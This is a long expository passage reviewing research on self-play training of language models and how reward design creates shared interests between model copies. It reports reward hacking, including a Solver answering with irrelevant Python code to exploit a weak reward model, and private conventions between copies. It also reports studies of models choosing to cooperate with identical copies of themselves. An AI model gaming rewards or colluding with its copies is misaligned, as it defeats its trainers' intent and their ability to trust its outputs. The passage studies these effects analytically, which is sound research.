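A training program can penalize draws even when its reward function doesn't. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a game called Adversarial Taboo. This was an early example of the method SPIRAL later used with other games. One copy, the attacker, knows a secret word and tries to get the other copy, the defender, to say it unwittingly. The defender tries to work out the word from the conversation and may guess once. If neither has won after five turns, the game is a tie.

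The stated reward is 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for both after a tie, so its shared part is always zero. But Cheng and colleagues found that training on negative rewards was unstable and damaged the model's general language ability, so they kept only the winner's moves from each game and discarded the loser's moves and all tied games. If the moves they kept count as 1 and the rest as 0, the rescaled score for a tie is −1, as in Sumo.

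A defender can nearly force a tie by saying little and never guessing. If ties earned a bonus, it could collect that bonus without any help from the attacker. The filter removes this incentive because such cautious play enters the training data only if the defender goes on to win.

The fine doesn't train the copies to concede either. Suppose the attacker gives the word away in a game that would have ended in a tie. The defender guesses it and wins. The program then trains the model on the defender's guess and discards the attacker's hint, because the hint came from the losing side.

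The copies also had few chances to adapt to each other. Cheng and colleagues froze a copy of the model, had it play both roles with about 50,000 secret words, and then trained the model on the games it had won in each role. They repeated this three times. Most of the newer systems update the model after every small batch of new games, so a habit in one role can quickly affect which moves are rewarded in the other.

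LLaMA-2-7B's average score across eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 52.6, and the larger Baichuan-2-13B's rose from 54.2 to 56.8. Self-play accounts for only part of these gains, because both models had first imitated games played by GPT-4, and imitation followed by ordinary instruction training had already raised their averages to 51.2 and 55.8.

Their win rates against GPT-4 also rose with each round. Cheng and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so two players who tied every game would each get 50%, the same as two who split the wins equally. The length of the games is more informative, because a tie always takes the full five turns. The self-play games became shorter over the three rounds, which suggests that the copies weren't settling into ties, unless the figures cover only games with a winner.

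Cheng and colleagues expected shorter games because they designed the reward to favour quick wins. As printed, however, their formula gives a larger total reward for a longer win. It divides the reward among the winner's turns, and the shares should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.56 for a win in one turn and 0.91 for a win in five. The exponent in the denominator is probably too large by one. If the program used the formula as printed, the games became shorter despite the larger reward for longer wins.

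## Language Self-Play: a quality score paid to both sides

In Divide-Fuse-Conquer and Adversarial Taboo, changes made for other reasons gave the copies a common interest in drawing or in avoiding draws. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) added a shared reward on purpose in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* and noted that it made their game "no longer zero-sum". They wanted to train a model without giving it any exercises, so they had one model play both the Challenger, which writes an instruction such as a question or a small task, and the Solver, which answers it.

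### Two versions of the reward

The Solver writes several answers to each instruction. A separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, gives each one a score $R$, and $V$ is the average of these scores. In the first version, LSP-Zero (the "Zero" stands for zero-sum), the Solver receives $R$ and the Challenger receives $-V$, so the Challenger gains by finding instructions that the Solver answers badly.

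The second version, LSP, adds a quality score $R_Q$ from 0 to 7. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before self-play, which reads the instruction and the answer together. With $V_Q$ for the average quality score over the answers to one instruction, the rewards are:

| Version | Solver, per answer | Challenger, per instruction | Shared part C | Competitive part Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSP-Zero | $R$ | $-V$ | 0 | $V$ |
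| LSP | $R + R_Q$ | $-V + V_Q$ | $V_Q$ | $V$ |

The last two columns split the average rewards into $Z$ and $C$, with the Solver as player 0. Both roles receive the full quality score, and they compete only over the reward model's score.

### Can the Challenger raise the Solver's score?

Two of the seven quality points depend only on the instruction, which must state an identifiable task and be clear, specific and well structured. The other five depend on the answer, including whether it covers the core of the question and whether the user would like its style. The Challenger can earn the first two points by itself, and it can make the other five easier to earn by asking an easier question. The quality score is therefore a coupled term. The Challenger also receives $V_Q$, so it benefits from raising the score, unlike the giver of the gift in the prisoner's dilemma.

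The Solver can't choose convenient instructions in return, and training gives it no credit for receiving them, because the program compares each answer only with other answers to the same instruction. An easy instruction raises all of their scores, and subtracting their average removes the increase. If the two roles settle on convenient exchanges, it will most likely happen through the Challenger's choice of instructions.

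An easier question usually raises both $V$ and $V_Q$, while the Challenger's reward is $V_Q - V$. It therefore gains from asking an easier question only if the quality score rises by more than the reward model's score. Here is an invented example:

| Instruction | V | V_Q | Challenger in LSP-Zero | Challenger in LSP | Challenger in LSP, V halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddled | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
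| clear and hard | 2 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 4 |
| clear and easy | 5 | 7 | −5 | 2 | 4.5 |

In LSP-Zero, the muddled instruction gives the Challenger the highest reward. Adding the shared quality score makes the clear, hard instruction the best choice, although the easy one has the highest quality score. But if the reward model used a scale half as wide, the easy instruction would be the best choice. Kuba and colleagues simply add the two scores and give no typical range for $R$, so the formulas don't determine which kind of instruction training favours.

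The shared quality score has a maximum of 7 points. If every exchange received all 7, the shared score would be constant, and training would depend only on the reward model's score, as in LSP-Zero.

### The Solver that answered in Python

Kuba and colleagues report that in some of their experiments the play eventually turned into "adversarial nonsense". The Solver answered most instructions with Python code, even where code was clearly unhelpful, because this earned high scores from the reward model, which came from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The Solver had found a weakness in the reward model, and the Challenger evidently failed to find instructions on which the trick didn't work. The two roles weren't colluding, because a high score for the Solver is a low reward for the Challenger.

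Kuba and colleagues used a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for the published comparisons and found it much more reliable. They don't report that LSP-Zero collapsed with it. Both versions also penalise the model for departing from its starting point, which Kuba and colleagues say keeps the Challenger from producing meaningless strings.

Language Self-Play trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the original Llama. A baseline that does use data was the same model trained on instructions from the Alpaca dataset with Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that MARSHAL modifies. Another run started self-play from this GRPO model.

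| Starting model | Win rate before self-play | After LSP-Zero | After LSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| original Llama | about 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama after GRPO | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The original model's win rate is about a third because Kuba and colleagues count its wins, ties and losses against itself as equally likely. Starting from the original Llama, both versions nearly matched training on real instructions, and the quality score made a difference of only about four answers. The difference was about 25 answers when starting from the GRPO model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the larger difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

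In the second experiment, most of LSP's net gain on AlpacaEval came from Vicuna, a set of 80 open-ended, conversational questions. The win rate on Vicuna rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, a gain of about 14 questions, compared with a net gain of about 18 across all of AlpacaEval. The first version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* claimed that self-play could beat training on data, but the later abstract drops that claim and adds tests in mathematics and coding.

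### A repair or a comfortable routine

Kuba and colleagues present the quality score as a fix for the contest over the reward model's score, which is useful only while that score reflects good answers. Once the Solver can win with irrelevant code, it learns little from harder questions. The quality score makes such answers less rewarding for the Solver and muddled questions less rewarding for the Challenger. Kuba and colleagues found that adding it let them continue training "effectively, indefinitely".

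The same formula could also reward a routine in which the Challenger writes tidy questions, the Solver writes tidy answers, and both get high scores from the judge. The judge's weights stay fixed, so training the two roles can't make its scoring more lenient. But both roles started from the same model as the judge, and the penalty for departing from that model keeps them close to it, so they may already write in a way that the judge rates highly.

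The sample instructions are evidence against a drift toward easy questions. After 500 rounds of training, the Challenger asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank, and after 1,500, for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The tasks get harder, and the last two are close to impossible. However, Kuba and colleagues don't say which version of the reward produced them, and LSP-Zero would probably make instructions harder too.

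The Solver's answers to these instructions fit the other reading better. The submarine answer includes a warning that the vessel may be impossible, followed by a neatly organised design with headings and bullet points. The design gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times. None of the seven quality criteria mentions accuracy, and several reward clear writing, organisation and style, so an exchange like this could score well on most of the seven.

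LSP made the model worse outside self-play on Koala, a part of AlpacaEval with typical chatbot requests, which also points to a narrowing of style. Kuba and colleagues think the likely cause is that their method pushes the training instructions toward a "structured, orderly style", and they refer to both the quality criteria and the sample instructions. This is the closest the paper comes to evidence of a shared routine.

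But self-play can narrow a model's outputs even without a shared quality score. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures the variety of outputs from a three-billion-parameter coding model that writes and solves its own problems. Variety fell faster when training updated both roles than when it left the problem-writing role unchanged. The paper attributes this to two sets of updates putting more pressure on the same model.

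On balance, the evidence favors the repair reading. The reported failure made the Challenger worse, and GPT-4o, which judged the answers but was not part of the training, preferred LSP's in both experiments. The narrower style suggests that the repair may also have had the side effect described in the second reading, and GPT-4o's judgments may understate that effect if they favor tidy answers.

### Added rewards that each role earns alone

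In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add rewards without creating this kind of coupling. They train one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to provoke a mistake, and the defender answers it. A separate classifier then labels the request and the answer.

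| Term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| harm | plus for a harmless answer, minus for a harmful one | the opposite |
| refusal | plus for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, minus otherwise | the opposite |
| format | plus or minus for its own format | plus or minus for its own format |
| faithful rewriting | none | plus if a harmful request stays harmful or a harmless one stays harmless, minus otherwise |

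The first two terms cancel when we add the rewards. With $f_D$ and $f_A$ for the two format terms and $v_A$ for the attacker's rewriting term, the shared part is

$$C = \frac{f_D + f_A + v_A}{2}.$$

Each of the three terms in this sum depends on the output of the role that receives it, so the terms are separable. As in UnstableBaselines, normalisation removes them once both roles reliably meet the requirements.

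Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms would break the zero-sum structure if counted as part of the game. They instead treat these terms as soft constraints on what each role may do, and the zero-sum contest takes place within those constraints. This works because one can check each constraint by looking at one role. In Language Self-Play, the two quality points for a clear instruction would fit the same interpretation, but the five points for the answer would not, because they depend on what both roles write.

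Other systems also try to keep questions sensible, but without rewarding both roles for a good exchange. In *SAGE*, the role that sets a problem earns a positive reward only if it can solve the problem and its opponent can't. This discourages impossible problems and gives no reward for easy ones. *J-Zero* (2026) rewards the Challenger for difficulty, diversity and validity, and describes the result as "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". The diversity and validity terms apply to the tasks, so they don't necessarily give the Challenger a reason to help the Solver.

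### Collapse with and without a shared reward

Removing the shared part of the reward wouldn't guarantee useful training. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable challenger has several ways to maximise its own reward without teaching the solver anything useful.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what keeps such training stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs in one role and predict their output in the other. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They switched this filter on or off and varied both rewards.

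The Solver was rewarded either for a correct answer or for agreement, the share of its 16 sampled answers that matched. The program writer, which Pu and colleagues call the Proposer, received 1 minus the share of answers that matched either the true output or the output it had claimed. We can work out from these formulas when both roles receive the maximum reward of 1, while the accuracies come from the paper. The programs in the last column are expressions in a small artificial language, and each expression has exactly one possible value.

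| Proposer compares answers with | Solver's reward | Both receive 1 when | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true output | correctness | never | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| true output | agreement | all answers agree and are wrong | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| claimed output | correctness | answers are right and the claim is wrong | not tested | 0.006 | 0.58 |
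| claimed output | agreement | all answers agree and differ from the claim | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language. In the first row, the average rewards always add up to 1, so the copies can't raise their total by cooperating. The Python training still collapsed without the filter, which shows that a shared reward isn't necessary for collapse. Pu and colleagues found that programs with unpredictable outputs had filled the training data.

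In the second row, the Solver's agreement without the filter exceeded its accuracy by almost 1 within about 200 steps, so nearly all of its answers matched and nearly all were wrong. Under the published formulas, both roles were then receiving almost the maximum reward. The Solver gains from agreeing with itself whatever the Proposer does, so these high rewards don't necessarily mean that the two roles cooperated at the expense of the task. With the filter on, training with the same rewards produced an accuracy of 0.67, even though unanimous wrong answers would still have given both roles the maximum reward.

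The collapse was faster when the Proposer compared answers with the true output than when it compared them with its own claim. Pu and colleagues suggest that a Proposer using the true output writes cleaner programs, on which the Solver reaches a consensus more easily. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

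Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the tasks matters more than adjusting the rewards. Their filter adds no common interest between the two roles, because it excludes bad programs instead of rewarding both roles for good ones. But it relies on running the programs, and no equally simple check exists for open-ended instructions like those in Language Self-Play. Pu and colleagues also didn't test a quality score like the one Kuba and colleagues use.

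Their experiments with a leaky filter show that final test scores can hide a problem in training. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. When it let through 40%, test accuracy on the same kind of task fell to 0.004. Similarly, a model could do well on AlpacaEval even if the gap between the Challenger and Solver's rewards and the quality of their exchanges had grown during training. Kuba and colleagues don't publish separate curves for the reward model's score and the quality score, which would help to show whether this happened.

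## Deal or No Deal: an experiment that varies the shared part

Most of the systems described so far have one fixed reward, so we can calculate the shared part but can't see what happens when it changes. An experiment by Liao and colleagues, released in June 2024, a year before SPIRAL, comes closer to a controlled test. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, negotiated under three objectives ranging from full cooperation to strict competition, while the rules of the game stayed the same.

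The game, Deal or No Deal, comes from a 2017 paper by Lewis and colleagues. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. The players exchange messages until one of them submits a private proposal listing what it will take. The other must then submit its own proposal without further discussion. If the two proposals add up exactly to the items available, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise, both score zero.

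### One number for the degree of common interest

Let $x$ and $y$ be the points that players 0 and 1 earn from their own items. Liao and colleagues reward each player with its own points plus $\lambda$ times the other's (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the MARSHAL setting of the same name):

$$R_0 = x + \lambda y, \qquad R_1 = y + \lambda x$$

Half the sum and half the difference of these are

$$C = \frac{(1+\lambda)(x+y)}{2}, \qquad Z = \frac{(1-\lambda)(x-y)}{2}.$$

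Raising $\lambda$ therefore enlarges the shared part and shrinks the competitive part. At $\lambda = 1$ the competitive part is gone, and at $\lambda = -1$ the shared part is. Here is a deal that earns player 0 seven points and player 1 four:

| λ | Objective | Rewards | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperative | 11, 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 0 | semi-competitive | 7, 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| −0.5 | not tested | 5, 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
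| −1 | strictly competitive | 3, −3 | 3 | 0 |

If the players don't agree, both get zero, whatever $\lambda$ is. When $\lambda$ is 0 or higher, a deal can't leave either player worse off than no deal. When $\lambda$ is negative, the player with fewer points gains from a deal only if it gets more than $-\lambda$ times the other player's points. At $\lambda = -0.5$, for example, it needs more than half as many. At $\lambda = -1$, that player does better by refusing any unequal deal.

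### Ten rounds of filtered imitation

In each round the model played 500 games against itself, and each game produced two transcripts, one from each player's perspective. Liao and colleagues kept the transcripts with above-average rewards and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. They repeated this for up to ten rounds.

This method either includes a transcript in the training data or leaves it out, so unlike a policy gradient, it never pushes the model away from a bad game. Under the cooperative objective, the two transcripts of a game have equal rewards, so they are either both included or both left out. Under the semi-competitive objective, a 7–4 deal may enter the training data from the first seat only.

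At the start, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, and its average reward under the semi-competitive objective was 0.4. Any transcript that earned even one point was therefore above average, so the first round rewarded almost any deal.

### Results with a shared part

| | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in self-play | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Highest possible average in self-play | 7.5 | 15 |
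| Agreement in self-play | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Average reward with humans | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement with humans | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Inconsistent messages | 27% → 6% | 24% → 4% |

A semi-competitive reward covers one player's items, while a cooperative reward covers both players'. The semi-competitive result of 5.8 per player is therefore 11.6 for the pair, compared with 12.1 under the cooperative reward. Removing the competitive part altogether raised the pair's total by only about half a point per game.

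This is consistent with the rule about failed deals. Each copy needs the other's agreement to earn anything, and a copy that claims more than its agreed share gets nothing. Even selfish copies therefore have a stable reason to agree, and GPT-3.5 had the most room to improve at reaching agreement. Liao and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to completing more games rather than bargaining better. In the semi-competitive games with humans, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when they excluded games without a deal.

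The objective had a clearer effect on how the copies talked. Cooperative dialogues became much longer over the rounds, and the copies often told each other their exact point values. Semi-competitive dialogues became shorter and used fewer distinct words. Liao and colleagues suggest that long arguments tended to end without a deal, so the filter removed them. The effect on vocabulary may depend on the training, because *CORE* (2025) found that models without such training use fewer distinct words when they cooperate in self-play.

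Playing with humans was a form of cross-play, and most of the improvement carried over. But the cooperative copies also seem to have adapted to each other. Their average reward with humans peaked at 11.6 and then fell before the tenth round. After that round, they reached agreement in 64% of games with humans and 91% of games with each other. Even perfect deals average about 15 points, so the 64% rate implies an average reward with humans of at most about 9.6. Some of the gap in agreement is due to human error, since people sometimes didn't finish reading the long messages.

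A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on semi-competitive games played by GPT-4, then applied self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the model's average reward fell from 5.8 to 3.6 with humans, but only from 5.8 to 5.6 in self-play.

### Strict competition and the inverted proposals

At $\lambda = -1$ the average reward in self-play is always zero, so Liao and colleagues measured progress by how often the copies agreed and how well the model did against GPT-4. The copies agreed more and more often. The model did not improve against GPT-4, as measured by 100 games per round, and in preliminary tests it failed to reach a deal with humans about 95% of the time.

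They attribute this to the model's tendency to submit what the *other* player should receive. Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and two copies agree that the first will take two books and the ball. The first copy then claims one book and two hats, and the second claims two books and the ball. The claims still add up, so the deal is valid, although each copy gets the share meant for the other. If a human took the second copy's place, both the human and the model would claim one book and two hats, and there would be no deal.

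Liao and colleagues blame a shortage of good examples. Strict competition produced few deals, so a handful of odd ones could make up much of the training data. A simple calculation shows how such an accident could grow. If each copy inverts its proposal with probability $p$, a deal requires that both do or neither does. The share of inverted proposals among valid deals, which the model then imitates, is

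$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

Starting from 60%, the habit would reach 69%, 84% and 96% in the next three rounds, while from 40% it would die out just as fast. As in the earlier game where both copies had to name the same word, training can settle on either convention, and which one it settles on may depend on a small sample.

The filter probably also contributed, because it put back a shared part that the reward had removed. Positive rewards were so rare that Liao and colleagues also kept transcripts of deals in which both players earned the same number of points. If a kept transcript counts as 1 and a discarded one as 0, the training data paid the copies as follows:

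| End of the game | Stated rewards | Kept transcripts | Shared part of what was kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| deal, player 0 ahead | positive, negative | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| deal, equal points | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| no deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A copy that is behind should refuse the deal under the stated rewards, but under the filter it loses nothing by agreeing, because its transcript gets discarded either way. The filter therefore favoured deals, much as the one in Adversarial Taboo penalised ties, so we would expect the agreement rate to rise, as it did. The inverted proposals are the clearest example so far of a private convention between copies. They helped both copies produce training data, but they couldn't raise both stated rewards, since those always sum to zero.

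Refusing a deal can be good play at $\lambda = -1$, so the low agreement rate with outsiders isn't necessarily a failure. But the model's score against GPT-4 didn't improve, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned when to refuse.

### The instructions changed with the reward

Liao and colleagues told the players their objective in the prompt. In the semi-competitive condition, for example, they told the model to maximise its own score while ensuring that its partner would agree. The three conditions therefore differ in both the instructions and the reward. The instructions alone had an effect. Before any training, GPT-3.5 made formatting or rule errors in 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones.

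A bonus hidden in training code is a different case, because the model is prompted to win while the reward includes something extra for both copies. Isolating the bonus's effect would require keeping the prompt fixed and changing only $\lambda$, in small steps, whereas Liao and colleagues went from no shared part to one containing all the points in the game. Their results show that copies can learn to agree when both benefit, but not how much common interest it takes to weaken competition or whether a policy gradient would have the same effect as filtered imitation.

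### Later experiments with policy gradients

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, come closest to filling the second gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in online self-play with a policy gradient, first rewarding each copy for its own points ($\lambda = 0$) and then for the sum of both copies' points ($\lambda = 1$).

In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

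The pair earns most when the player with the winning hand takes everything, for an average of 50 points each. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5. The table gives the average points per round after training:

| Trained on | Against its own copy | Against a model trained on the other reward |
|---|---|---|
| own points (λ = 0) | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| sum of points (λ = 1) | 49.9 | 17.5 |

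In Trust-and-Split, the copies trained only on their own points ($\lambda = 0$) told each other their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins. In Deal or No Deal, the same $\lambda$ produced nearly as many points for the pair as full cooperation did. The results differ because a greedy claim destroys the deal in Deal or No Deal, whereas in Trust-and-Split the player with the losing hand gets 5 points by claiming all the coins and 0 by letting the other player take them.

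That greedy claim costs the other player 50 points, so it should take only a little common interest to discourage it. If the player with the winning hand claims all ten coins and the other claims $c$, the second player's reward is

$$\frac{10c + 1000\lambda}{10 + c}.$$

This rises with $c$ if $\lambda$ is below 0.1 and falls if $\lambda$ is above 0.1. In a single round, a player should therefore stop competing for the other's coins once a tenth of the other's points count towards its own reward. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the policy gradient leads to full defection below $\lambda = 0.25$ and to full cooperation only above 0.67. Piche and colleagues didn't test values between 0 and 1, so the 0.1 threshold is a prediction from the payoffs.

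In a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, repeated for ten rounds, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all cooperated to some extent at first but stopped when trained on their own reward. The copies could return each other's help in later rounds, but that wasn't enough to sustain cooperation.

A different training rule could sustain cooperation. Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the credit for each move. The term favours moves that help the other player when the player's own recent results have been good, and moves that hurt the other player when they have been bad. With $\lambda$ still at 0, the resulting models averaged 41.6 points against their own copies in Trust-and-Split and 26.2 against the greedy models, although two of the eight training runs produced greedy models. The reward formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether copies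 cooperate.

In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a result like the one at $\lambda = -1$, the competitive end. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in self-play on a zero-sum trading game from TextArena. The games got longer and the training reward rose, but the win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. The average reward of two copies can't rise in a zero-sum game, so the increase probably came from the format reward that Wang and colleagues also used.

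Their explanation is that nearly all games began to end the same way. The reward then equals the baseline, so the model has nothing left to learn from. To fix this, they lower the credit for the most common outcome and raise it for rare ones. The average win rate on the trading game against three outside models, including the same Gemini 2.0 model, rose from 16.8% with SPIRAL's method to 32.4% with this change.

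The remedy can itself create a common interest. Suppose draws are the most common outcome and each seat's recent average has ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. At full strength, the published formula assigns −0.4 to a draw in both seats, 1.4 to a win and −0.6 to a loss. This makes $d$ −0.8 on the rescaled measure for draws, a penalty nearly as large as the one in Sumo, although the game's own rewards still sum to zero.

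Other work varies the common interest by changing the game, as MARSHAL does by mixing cooperative and competitive games. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests models on several kinds of games without training them further. Knowing that the other player was an identical model helped some models when the two players had to make matching choices, but not when they had to make different ones. In that case, it could even lead both players to the same unsuitable choice.

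In *MiniHedgemony*, the student project with the passive wargame players, Wang and Soatto changed the reward instead of the game. They gave each side its own network and trained it against frozen versions of the other, so this kind of mutual passivity doesn't require shared weights.

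## Whether this training teaches a model to cooperate with its copy

When both copies of a model get more reward during self-play, the model may have learned a skill that each copy uses alone, a habit that raises both copies' rewards in that particular game, or a general disposition to cooperate with copies of itself. The training curves can look the same in all three cases, but the model's behavior differs between them when the game or the opponent changes.

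| What the model has learned | Example | Same game, unfamiliar opponent | New game, copy as opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a skill | writing valid answers | still writes valid answers | writes valid answers if the format is similar |
| a habit | delaying a win, playing safe | still delays or plays safe | does so only if the new game resembles the old one |
| a disposition toward copies | giving up an advantage because the opponent is a copy | stops cooperating | cooperates if both can gain, especially when told who the opponent is |

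Self-play is poorly suited to teaching a model to treat copies differently from other opponents, because its opponent in training is nearly always a copy. A model that goes easy on everybody and a model that goes easy only on copies would play identical games in training, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Good results against other models, such as SPIRAL's against Gemini, are weak evidence about how a model treats its copies, because a model that goes easy only on copies could achieve them too.

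### Reasoning about an identical player

A model could also cooperate with its copy because it has worked out that it should. In the 1980s the writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. A player who knows the other thinks exactly as it does can assume both will reach the same conclusion. It therefore compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice, and picks the best.

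Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) associates it with evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control".

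In the draw game from earlier, two copies that both play safe get $d$ each, two that both attack average 0, and one that attacks a safe opponent gets $t$. With $d = 0.1$ and $t = 0.4$, superrational players play safe because mutual safety gives them 0.1 and mutual attack gives them 0. The self-play update leads to attack instead.

Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium that varies between these two ways of thinking according to a similarity value $b$ from 0 to 1. This value is the probability that the other player changes strategy along with you. At $b = 0$, the equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. At $b = 1$, the players are exact copies and must choose whatever is best for both.

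Applying this to the draw game takes one line. If a copy leaves mutual safety to attack, then with probability $b$ the other attacks too and it gets 0, and with probability $1 - b$ it attacks alone and gets $t$. Mutual safety therefore holds if $d \geq (1 - b)\,t$, or

$$b \geq 1 - \frac{d}{t}.$$

(Attacking only some of the time never does better than the best of always and never attacking, so it doesn't change the condition.)

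| Score for a draw, with t = 0.4 | What self-play learns | What exact copies would choose | Similarity needed for mutual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | attack | attack | no value is enough |
| 0 | attack | no preference | 100% |
| 0.02 | attack | safe | 95% |
| 0.1 | attack | safe | 75% |
| 0.5 | depends on the starting point | safe | 0% |

Cooperation requires reasoning about a copy only when $d$ is positive but below $t$. In that range, ordinary self-play trains against cooperation. With a bonus of 0.5, mutual safety is stable even for selfish players. With $d = 0$, identical reasoners gain nothing by coordinating because their average reward is zero whatever they do, as in every zero-sum game.

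Some current models do reason this way. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at 100%.

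A second model then classified the arguments in the written reasoning. The player's own benefit was important throughout, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers in some cases. This supports the view that the models thought cooperation served their own interest.

But the models' choices didn't always depend on real evidence of similarity. The Gemini and Claude models also responded to scores that were random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Part of the effect may come from merely mentioning similarity. Kundu and colleagues did no training, so the models' reasoning predates their study. It plausibly came from written discussions of such dilemmas, though nobody has traced its origin.

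### Why self-play doesn't learn to reason this way

Superrational reasoning depends on a correlation between the two copies' choices that self-play data don't contain. The program samples each copy's move separately, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a copy that plays safe is no more likely to meet a safe opponent than one that attacks is. Each update changes both copies together, but the policy gradient compares moves within a batch, during which neither copy changes.

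Training a model on its own outputs can remove a tendency to treat its choices as evidence of things they don't cause. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that imitates an expert stock trader. The expert buys only when the price is about to rise, so the model predicts a profit after any purchase, including its own uninformed ones. Training on its own trades removes this mistake. The example has no second player, and a model that treats its move as evidence of its copy's move isn't simply mistaken, because the two share weights. But in a batch of self-play games, the copies sample their moves independently, so one copy's move looks as unrelated to the other's as the stock price does to an uninformed purchase.

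Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a general result of this kind. They study situations where the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as its action. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, where someone who can predict your policy fills an opaque box only if you are going to leave a second, transparent box alone. In their version, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the policy, but a policy of taking one box earns 10 and a policy of taking both earns 5.

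Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best available, given that the learner follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can't settle on the better policy of taking one. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium.

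In the draw game with $d = 0.1$, only mutual attack passes this test. With $d = 0.5$, three policies are ratifiable: always attacking, always playing safe, and playing safe 80% of the time. The 80% policy is also the threshold between learning to attack and learning to play safe. Bell and colleagues don't study policy gradients, but the self-play update is zero at the same three points, so the conclusion also applies to this game.

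The result may not hold for a learner that stops trying some actions. It no longer finds out what it is missing, so it may settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable. For example, a model that always played safe would never observe that attacking pays off. Under a policy gradient, change becomes very slow long before the model always plays safe. If a single weight controls the probability $s$ of playing safe, the factor $s(1-s)$ that slows the change is about 250 times smaller at 99.9% safe play than at 50%. Self-play with a small draw bonus would therefore not create mutual safe play, but it might fail to remove it from a model that already played safe before this training.

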